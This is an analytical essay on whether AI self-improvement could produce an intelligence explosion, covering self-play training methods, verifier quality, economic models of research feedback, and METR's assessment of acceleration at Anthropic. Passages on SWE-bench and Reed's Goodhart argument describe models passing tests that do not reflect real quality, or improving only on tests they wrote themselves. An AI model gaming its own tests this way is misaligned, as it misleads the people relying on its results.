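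The model also gets a reward for setting tasks of the right difficulty. A task that it always or never solves earns nothing, and any other task earns

reward for setting the task = 1 − share of attempts that solve it

A task's reward is 0.875 if one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.125 if seven in eight succeed. As the model improves, its old tasks stop earning rewards and it has to set harder ones. This also saves much of the computing power that ordinary RLVR wastes on problems that are too hard or too easy.

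Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, compared their own method with Absolute Zero. Absolute Zero raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on a standard mathematics test from 68.2% to 76.2%. On the 2025 AIME competition, the model solved four problems out of 30, up from two, and its score on a set of quantitative science questions fell slightly. Its creative writing seems to have improved only a little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Absolute Zero's dependence on tasks that a program can check.

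Running a program can reveal something that neither the model nor any person knew, which a vote or a judge's opinion cannot do. The score stays correct however good the model becomes, so a judge's ability doesn't limit how far the model can improve. Go programs surpassed people under similar conditions, by playing against themselves under exact rules.

The main weakness is in the choice of tasks. Rewards are based on difficulty rather than usefulness, so a program that scrambles digits in an obscure way can score as high as one that contains a new algorithm. A model could keep improving at its own puzzles without improving at anything else. Choosing worthwhile problems is a large part of research judgement, and the model gets no feedback on it. Setting and solving endless tasks also requires computing power, whatever the reward design.

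### Turning open-ended work into a game

Wang and colleagues' own method tries to bring exact checking to writing. It uses a general idea they call reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). The program hides a fact, has the model do open-ended work that depends on that fact, and then tests the model with a question about it. The program chose the fact, so it can check the answer exactly.

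Their version resembles the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Five copies of a model write a story from the same prompt, but one of them, the spy, gets the prompt with a fifth of the text missing. Each then reads all five stories and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote. Voters get 1 for a correct vote and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on the votes against them:

spy's reward = −β × (votes for the spy − average votes for the others)

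The other four share what the spy loses, and any of them who drew more suspicion than the rest gets a penalty. Suppose the spy gets three votes, two of the others get one each, and all the weights in the formula are 1. The others average 0.5 votes, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The two who drew a vote get 0.125 each and the two who drew none get 1.125 each, which adds up to 2.5.

In a blind comparison, ten PhD students ranked stories that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote before and after training with the game. They preferred the trained model's story 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. Training against rubrics with GPT-4o as the judge produced stories that GPT-4o rated about as good, but the judging cost around $900.

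Wang and colleagues also played the game with mathematics texts. The model's score on the standard mathematics test stalled at about 72% when the voters were frozen but reached 79.5% when they kept training, as one would expect if a judge has to improve along with its student. Most of the gain came in the first 40 of 100 rounds, and the last 40 added less than a point. The judge and the student improved together and then levelled off, with no sign that their progress was speeding up.

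The same experiments measured how training on mathematics affects story writing, which the studies of transfer did not. After playing the game with mathematics texts, the model wrote worse stories than before, as judged by GPT-4o, which preferred them to the original model's only 41% of the time. Training on summaries improved stories, and vice versa. These results come from one small model and an LLM judge, and larger models may behave differently, but the decline in stories is evidence against the idea that practice in mathematics improves everything.

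The method is only partly "self-verifiable". The program can check the votes exactly, but a writer's reward depends on what the voters think of its story, and the voters are LLM judges. The method is new in training these judges on a question with a known answer, so they can become better than they were at the start without help from a person or a stronger model. But the voters learn to detect missing information. Once four stories show no sign of it, the game rewards a brilliant story little more than one that is merely complete. Nostalgebraist's proposal to reward a model for resembling a particular author has a similar limit.

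### How good the outside checks are

The methods that clearly get beyond what their models already know do so because something outside the models, such as an encyclopedia or a running program, determines the correct answer. These checks also only approximate what people want.

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its solution. METR found that maintainers of such projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the tests. If a company used those tests as a reward, nearly half of the successes it reinforced would be work that the project didn't want. METR had found the same gap between working code and usable code in its smaller study of 18 tasks.

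Programs that check mathematical answers can also make mistakes, because they have to recognise when two different expressions mean the same thing. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and equations, using different verifiers to compare its answers with the correct ones. One verifier, a small language model, agreed with human graders in 83% of a set of disputed cases, but training against it lowered the model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. Training against a verifier that agreed with the graders in 95% of the cases raised the score to 31.8. An old rule-based verifier agreed in only 6%, partly because the researchers had picked cases where it disagreed with another grader, but training against it still raised the score to 16.3. A verifier's agreement with graders on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide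 to how well it will work in training.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues instead that this kind of training is robust to wrong rewards. Both results are possible because random errors do less harm than consistent ones, as in the essay example.

Better checks are also starting to take much less work to produce. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude, working with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs that it found. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Unlike a test suite, which tries a limited number of inputs, a proof can cover all of them. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to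 a set size.

A developer could use proofs like these as rewards. "No memory errors" means the same thing in every library, so nobody has to write a new answer key for each program. Better models can prove more properties of more programs, which gives the next models more tasks with exact rewards. This is a real feedback loop in programming, which matters a great deal for building AI. But a developer still has to specify each property. That is easy for memory errors but much harder for the qualities that maintainers found missing in working code, and nobody has formally defined what makes an experiment worth running.

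## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

A rapid rise to superintelligence depends more on skill at AI research, including choosing experiments, than on any other skill. Suppose AI stalled at the human level in law, history and business because nobody could score the work. An AI that was superhuman at AI research could still look for a training method that needs no scores in those fields, or one that learns from far fewer examples. But if AI's skill at AI research stalls, its other skills will improve only as fast as people can improve the methods.

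### The parts of AI research that give scores

Much of the daily work of AI research is easy to score, such as speeding up training code, which Claude made 52 times as fast. Small training runs are easy to score too, because researchers can compare the loss, which measures the error in the model's predictions, before and after a change. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that this horizon is about 20 times as long on easily verified software tasks as on METR's standard set. He had expected it to be four times as long.

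Choosing a research direction gives no such score. If a laboratory spends six months on a new kind of memory for its models, nobody learns what the same people would have achieved on something else. Full-size training runs produce results, but they cost too much to practise on. If a small run costs $100 and a full-size one $100 million, testing a GRPO group of 16 research proposals would cost $1,600 at the small size and $1.6 billion at the full size. A model can therefore practise only on small runs, and deciding which small results will hold up at full size also takes judgement.

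Even on small runs, the models' advantage shrinks as the work gets harder. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. It measured the costs of AI, human labour and experiments in dollars, and found that people spent about $2,500 per 1% speedup. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents give better value than people on small budgets but fall behind as budgets grow.

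### Lambert's brakes and Greenblatt's reply

In *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects in 2025, Lambert used this unevenness to argue against an intelligence explosion. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI speeds up AI research, first by a factor of 2 and eventually by a factor of 100. Lambert objected that the systems furthest above human level, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that consisted entirely of the game. Some parts of AI research are similar, including lowering the loss and processing more text per second, but he did not think those parts were limiting progress.

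Lambert thought progress depended on exploring data, building intuitions and occasionally committing a large training run to a hunch. His own team had found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that no one could have reached through step-by-step improvement. He thought an AI that optimises narrow signals might make each model a bit better, but doubted that it would have had the idea of training GPT-3. He also thought laboratories had too little computing power to let AI researchers use it freely. He expected a great deal of progress but no "obvious acceleration".

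Greenblatt replied in the comments that *AI 2027* already allows for most of this. In the scenario, automating all the engineering makes research only five times as fast (he would have guessed three), and larger speedups come after AI matches the best people at the whole job, including the messy parts. The key question is how long that second step takes, and Greenblatt guessed it would take people 3 to 10 years without AI help. He based this on the field having taken about ten years to get from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to GPT-4, though he conceded that growth in computing power drove much of that progress.

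He also suggested training research judgement by rewarding a model when its insight improves a small training run, or by having it forecast the results of runs. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that a change will lower the loss. A standard score is the squared error, which is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the loss falls and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, a model gets the lowest total error by giving accurate probabilities. A laboratory already has the results of its past experiments, so training on forecasts would require few new ones. A model that forecasts well could then rank a hundred proposals before any of them were tested.

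I think forecasting the outcomes of runs is the best answer to the claim that research taste has no verifier, because the outcome of a run is a fact rather than a judge's opinion. But it covers only part of taste, since it teaches a model to choose among proposals that somebody has already made. A laboratory also has too few full-size runs to give a model much practice at forecasting them. Greenblatt hoped that skill from small runs would carry over to full-size ones, but he called the extent of that transfer a big unknown.

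Lambert was not persuaded. He thought that past gains in research speed had come from computing power rather than ability, and that the skills models were gaining didn't amount to scientific intuition. Experts at a July 2025 workshop were similarly divided. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers took the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others considered it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

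### A model of the feedback

Economists' models of innovation make the disagreement more precise. Let A be the level of AI software, defined so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Let E be research effort. Then, leaving out constants,

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is lower, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, because researchers partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement keeps falling.

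As long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Once AIs do it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

and each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets β at 1 and supposes that the first doubling takes a year.

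| λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years | 8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.5 times | 2 years | 9 hours |

This is the same kind of threshold as Yudkowsky's k. If λ is below β, AI still improves itself, but each round takes longer than the last and there is no foom. If λ is above β, each round is shorter.

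Crossing the threshold leads to a foom in the usual sense only if the first doubling is fast or λ is well above β. With λ = 1.2, about seven years pass before a doubling takes less than a month. By then, software would be some 260,000 times as efficient as at the start, and physical limits might well intervene first. If the first doubling takes a month, those seven years become seven months, and further doublings take less than three days. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a human-level researcher from a superintelligence.

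Past data do not show which side of the threshold software is on. One estimate of λ ÷ β, based on earlier software progress, has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. If β is 1, each doubling would take 1.13 times as long as the last at the low end of that interval and 0.37 times as long at the high end.

### When only some of the work gets faster

The model treats research as pure thought, but researchers also wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight of them spent on coding, reading and analysis and two on waiting for a training run. If AI did the first part instantly and left the second unchanged, the project would still take two days. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast,

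overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 80%, a tenfold speedup of that part makes the whole 3.6 times as fast, and a hundredfold speedup makes it 4.8 times as fast. The overall speedup can never exceed 5. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If human researchers would double the efficiency of AI software once a year, the fastest possible doubling would take ten weeks. Efficiency would then grow 32-fold in a year, which is very fast, but progress would not keep accelerating.

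The cap assumes that every project needs the same experiments however cheap thinking becomes. Researchers with time to spare could plan experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or stop hopeless ones sooner. Greenblatt has used a more flexible formula, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Under this formula, a hundredfold increase in labour alone makes progress about 12.6 times as fast, and there is no upper limit to the speedup from adding labour. But if experiment compute stays fixed, the feedback loop is weaker, because only the labour part grows with A. A λ of 1.2 then acts like 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66, so each doubling takes about 1.27 times as long as the last and the explosion does not sustain itself.

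Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* gives this as its main answer to the two obstacles it identifies, the fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation. Past algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips might run more and more experiments and train each generation faster. If experiments become more efficient as fast as software improves, the full λ of 1.2 applies again and progress accelerates.

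This works for experiments of a fixed size. If some ideas show their value only in models as large as the newest ones, researchers must keep enlarging their experiments, and the savings disappear. The case for a software-driven foom therefore depends a good deal on how well small experiments predict large ones. Making those predictions is also the skill that is hard to teach a model by training it on small runs.

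### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for a rapid rise. As Riley Harris summarises it, the hypothesis is the extraordinary claim that AI will become many times as intelligent as the most intelligent person within years or months at most. Several of Thorstad's objections concern quantities in the model.

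Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by one leading estimate research productivity fell 18-fold over that time, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more. Thorstad uses this against Bostrom, who had treated the doublings as the product of roughly constant effort. The fall in productivity is good evidence that β is well above zero, but it doesn't show that β exceeds λ. One commenter who defended the paper agreed that diminishing returns are not decisive, but said that believers in an explosion still need to give a strong argument that the returns are high enough.

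Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in 50 years, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains. Each doubling of A in the table may therefore add only one fixed step in ability, so that ten doublings bring ten steps rather than a thousandfold gain. Superintelligence would then be further away, but with λ above β the steps would still come faster and faster.

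The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a gain in intelligence always brings at least as large a gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad answers that Chalmers's evidence, such as how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person, shows this only at some levels of intelligence. I find this the strongest of the objections, because λ and β need not stay constant, and a loop above the threshold at the human level could fall below it a few doublings later.

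Tom Davidson of Forethought and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply to such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, they offer a mathematical model and evidence that returns in machine learning may be high enough for rapid growth. The estimate of 0.82 to 2.42 is part of that evidence, so it supports the claim that an explosion is possible more than the claim that one is likely.

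One reader objected to the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to computing power, arguing that identical copies of an AI don't bring the different ideas and training that separate people do. Kirk-Giannini answered by imagining a company that could either copy a researcher called Ava or hire more engineers. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, while each new hire would on average be worse than the last. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots.

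Even a mild version of the objection matters if λ is close to the threshold. If effort grows only as A^0.8, a λ of 1.2 has the same effect as a λ of 0.96, so a loop that would have accelerated slows down.

### Anthropic's plots

In June 2026 Anthropic published internal data on how much AI was contributing to its work. In the second quarter, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

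Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could read how the session had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, because Anthropic picked the 129 moments for the researcher's mistakes.

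In a further experiment, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments and did excellent research, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

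Anthropic sees all this as the start of a compounding process. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is now good at this. Even if Claude never develops research taste, each person can direct far more work. The company thinks the most likely future is one in which people still set directions and efficiency gains keep compounding. It acknowledges Amdahl's law and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If AI eventually builds its own successors, Anthropic expects the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods to determine the pace of progress.

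The code figure is weaker evidence of research speed than it seems. METR (2026) considers two explanations for the eightfold rise. Code might have become at least 23 times as fast to produce, but other work kept researchers from using much more of it. Or it might have become only modestly faster to produce, with each extra piece quite valuable. If code were both very fast to produce and very valuable, researchers would have produced more than eight times as much.

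Greenblatt also doubted the poll. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that the number, taken literally, would mean AI benefited Anthropic as much as having staff who worked four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. He considered that very unlikely at the time.

### A bigger model from outside the loop

Anthropic wants readers to take the heights of the lines on the plots as a measure of how fast Claude is improving. On that reading, faster coding leads to better models, which speed up coding again, so capability C grows exponentially (dC/dt ∝ C). Nostalgebraist interprets the plots differently. The heights also measure capability itself, because a better model writes more code and succeeds more often. Nostalgebraist sees a step up to a new plateau when Mythos arrives, not a smooth exponential. The smooth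 parts might come from averaging and from people learning to use the new model.

Nostalgebraist would bet that Mythos is better mainly because Anthropic trained it with much more computing power. That power comes from data centres, which "come online at their own pace" however much code Claude writes. If so, all the plotted measures rose once because of a larger model that came from outside the feedback loop, and Claude's extra code had little to do with it.

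One reader replied that code can substitute for computing power. The computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, so faster work on efficiency should help a lot, unless the need to run experiments limits it. Another reader pointed to research on memory and self-monitoring, which doesn't strictly depend on larger models.

The data available in the spring fitted nostalgebraist's account fairly well. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, guessed that Mythos had used about 10²⁷ calculations in training and belonged to a new, larger tier of models. It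 suggested that progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend. Todd cautioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that Mythos was a single data point.

Older data can't settle the matter because AI's time horizon and computing power have both grown exponentially since 2019, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their forecasting model assumes that investment in computing power also drives better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start, so the model can't count as evidence against one.

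The useful data would separate the two sources of progress:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose a new model was trained with 10 times the computing power of last year's model, but last year's methods would have needed 30 times as much to match it. Better software then contributed a factor of 3. If AI is speeding up research, the software factor should grow from year to year, including between models of the same size. If nostalgebraist is right, it should stay near 3, while the computing power factor jumps whenever a large data centre opens. To tell whether AI caused any growth in the software factor, one would also need to know how many people worked on the software and how much computing power their experiments used.

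Outsiders have almost none of these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers to report how the company divides up its computing power and how much of its research is led by AI. Those figures would help, but they wouldn't give the software factor.

### What METR found

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give results from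 1.1 to 2.9.

Two pieces of evidence count against nostalgebraist's interpretation in its original form. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The shape of the curve has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they continue the faster climb.

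It is also evidence against Lambert's prediction of no obvious acceleration. Most forecasters underestimated how soon acceleration would come. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) put it at 8%. Anthropic may be two thirds of the way to a threefold acceleration in 2026.

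But outsiders can't check the most important steps. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

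The public Epoch Capabilities Index offers an independent check. Like Anthropic's version, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this method can put models on the same scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes.

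The best score on the public index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. That five-point gain would have taken more than four months at the old rate, but it took about two. This is consistent with a doubling, but one pair of releases is weak evidence because scores rise in jumps. The next year should be much more informative. The score would reach about 188 by November 2027 at the old rate and about 202 at double that rate, and it should be higher still if the speedup compounds.

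AI progress can accelerate without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People invented the method for training these models, and a discovery like that can speed up progress for a while without making the next discovery come sooner.

All these measures also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where we would expect fast progress even if the ceiling argument is right. The rate of progress on the index could therefore double while models improved much more slowly at choosing research directions. The measures may also be becoming less reliable even for tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder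 to measure.

### How much of the speedup belongs to AI

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from METR's figure. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, so if compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the software speedup. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that labour has to become roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve times.

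These estimates agree surprisingly well, but they aren't fully independent checks on whether AI was responsible. Cotra's calculation assumes that labour caused the speedup and that experiment compute grew as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

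Greenblatt's formula shows why the difference is so large. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of software progress, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If compute doubles relative to that trend, labour only has to double to produce the same observed progress.

METR's findings don't refute a revised version of nostalgebraist's objection. The extra computing power may have gone into experiments rather than one very large model, but it still came from data centres that Claude can't build by writing code. An AI company can accelerate this way as long as it can keep increasing the rate at which it buys chips. A foom on a fixed supply of chips would have to happen without this source of acceleration.

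Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an earlier warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

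Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that time. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, and divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

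Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. The third link looks somewhat stronger too. He has changed his mind only a little about the second. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of experiments makes extra labour almost worthless, but the shortage could still become serious later. This is consistent with Amdahl's law. If AI can speed up 80% of the work, doubling the overall pace requires only a 2.7-fold speedup of that part, but a fivefold gain requires an infinite one.

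Progress could also run at twice the old speed with a loop below the threshold. Replacing scarce human labour with plentiful AI labour gives research effort a large one-time increase, which speeds up progress even if λ is 0.7. Each later doubling would then take longer than the one before, unless more chips made up the difference. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to observe several further doublings with computing power held roughly constant, but Anthropic has been buying more computing power throughout.

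## Skills whose feedback comes only from the world

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* that there is a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Many people in the industry expect that once AI takes over AI research, superintelligence in every other field will soon follow. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, disagrees. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company, because they would have nothing to practise on.

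### Practice, records and markets

Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI models get good at whatever they practise. When he wrote, in May 2026, a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but couldn't come close to practising law, and could still lose at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds simulated training tasks, says an engineer spends a week building each one to address a single failure seen in a leading model. If models gain skills through one fix at a time, Reed sees no reason why that should change when AI takes over the research. The experiments on transfer support a weaker version of this argument, since practising mathematics did improve a model at some other things.

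The next step in the argument is that AI companies lack records of most work. Programming is an exception, because many programmers store their projects on GitHub, which keeps the code and its history of changes. For other jobs, the internet mostly has descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed writes that there is "no Github for" closing a Series B (a start-up's second big round of investment), winning a knife fight or negotiating with the Houthis. Training a model on what people have written about such things is like training AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, on chess commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

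Reed argues that many tasks have no examples to learn from, so the usual answer, that a better learner would need fewer examples, doesn't apply to them. A learner 1,000 times as efficient as current models could learn as much from 10 examples as they do from 10,000, but it would still learn nothing without any.

Reed doubts that the AIs could simulate the missing practice, because AIs in a data centre would have to judge their progress by tests they had written themselves, and a model can get better at a test of becoming president without becoming any more electable. As evidence, he cites the large share of SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic grading but that maintainers would reject. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI would appear to approach superintelligence while improving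 only on its own tests.

The other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. A central planner cannot calculate the right prices, because they depend on what millions of people know and want, and much of that emerges only when people choose. Suppose a company wants to know how many households would pay $40 for a new kitchen tool. The number isn't recorded anywhere, and many customers couldn't say whether they would buy it, because they won't have to decide until the tool goes on sale. On this view, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate the data, because the answer doesn't exist until then. Reed calls this argument more speculative than the others and says he is not sure he fully understands Hayek.

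So superintelligence outside coding would have to come through deployment, with AI systems doing real jobs and companies collecting the results. An AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras, but that would also be slow and expensive. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years, but he disputes how fast superintelligence will come and by what route.

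### What the board games show

Reed illustrates the argument with two board games, Dominion and Twilight Imperium. Plenty of people have published strategy advice for Dominion, and Claude can write compellingly about it but isn't great at playing it. Its training rewarded advice that looks good, and nobody checked whether the advice won games. Twilight Imperium takes about twelve hours, so Reed plays rarely and spends weeks planning, but his plans stop matching the game about five minutes in. He expects much the same to happen to an AI's plans when it starts acting in the world after a year of improving itself in a data centre.

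Both examples show that reading about a skill is no substitute for practising it. They are weaker evidence that practice requires the outside world. Dominion has complete written rules, so a program could play it against itself millions of times inside a data centre, as AlphaZero did with chess. Self-play would also work for most of Twilight Imperium, but human players, who make and break alliances, are hard to simulate. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for skills that depend on how people respond, and weak for skills that a model lacks only because nobody has set up the practice.

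Hayek's point implies that nobody can know in advance how the market will respond, but some entrepreneurs still guess much better than others. If one company picks a winning product three times in ten and its rival once in ten, the first will do very well despite being wrong most of the time. An AI could likewise guess far better than any person without having the data that Reed says doesn't exist. How much better depends on how predictable the market is, which nobody knows.

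### Sending out a learner

Forethought's September reply, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), concedes that a model trained to do AI research could not immediately do most other jobs. But it argues that the automated researchers would also design a new learning algorithm, and that learning algorithms transfer to new domains much better than trained models do. For example, a network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the AlphaZero training procedure produced networks that mastered each game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but it also enables people to understand string theory.

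Reed had anticipated something like this, and asked how researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Forethought proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then testing how quickly it learns very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a convoluted government IT system. The researchers would repeat this until they found an algorithm that transferred, and then do a final check on a few real-world tasks.

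This answers much of Reed's question. Sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains per example, is easy to measure on any task that is itself scored, so automated researchers could work to improve it without feedback from the outside world. But Forethought's examples are less helpful on how much data a learner needs. AlphaZero played millions of games of chess and then millions of games of Go, and transformers need huge collections of images or sounds to learn from. These examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields when each field supplies plenty of data, but Forethought needs an algorithm that works in fields that supply very little, and people are the only example of that.

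AI still needs far more data than people do to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour gets through about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 50,000 and a few million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's first 16 years all count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data.

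Bigger models alone won't close the gap. Patel's argument uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, which give a model's prediction error as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model could avoid. The published exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. When a developer divides computing power between size and text in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times as large as the text term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether. The text term could then grow 1.82-fold with no change in the loss, so the model would need 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less text. Patel rounds this to ten. Lower loss might bring more than proportional gains in learning ability, but on this formula something other than size has to supply the remaining factor of thousands.

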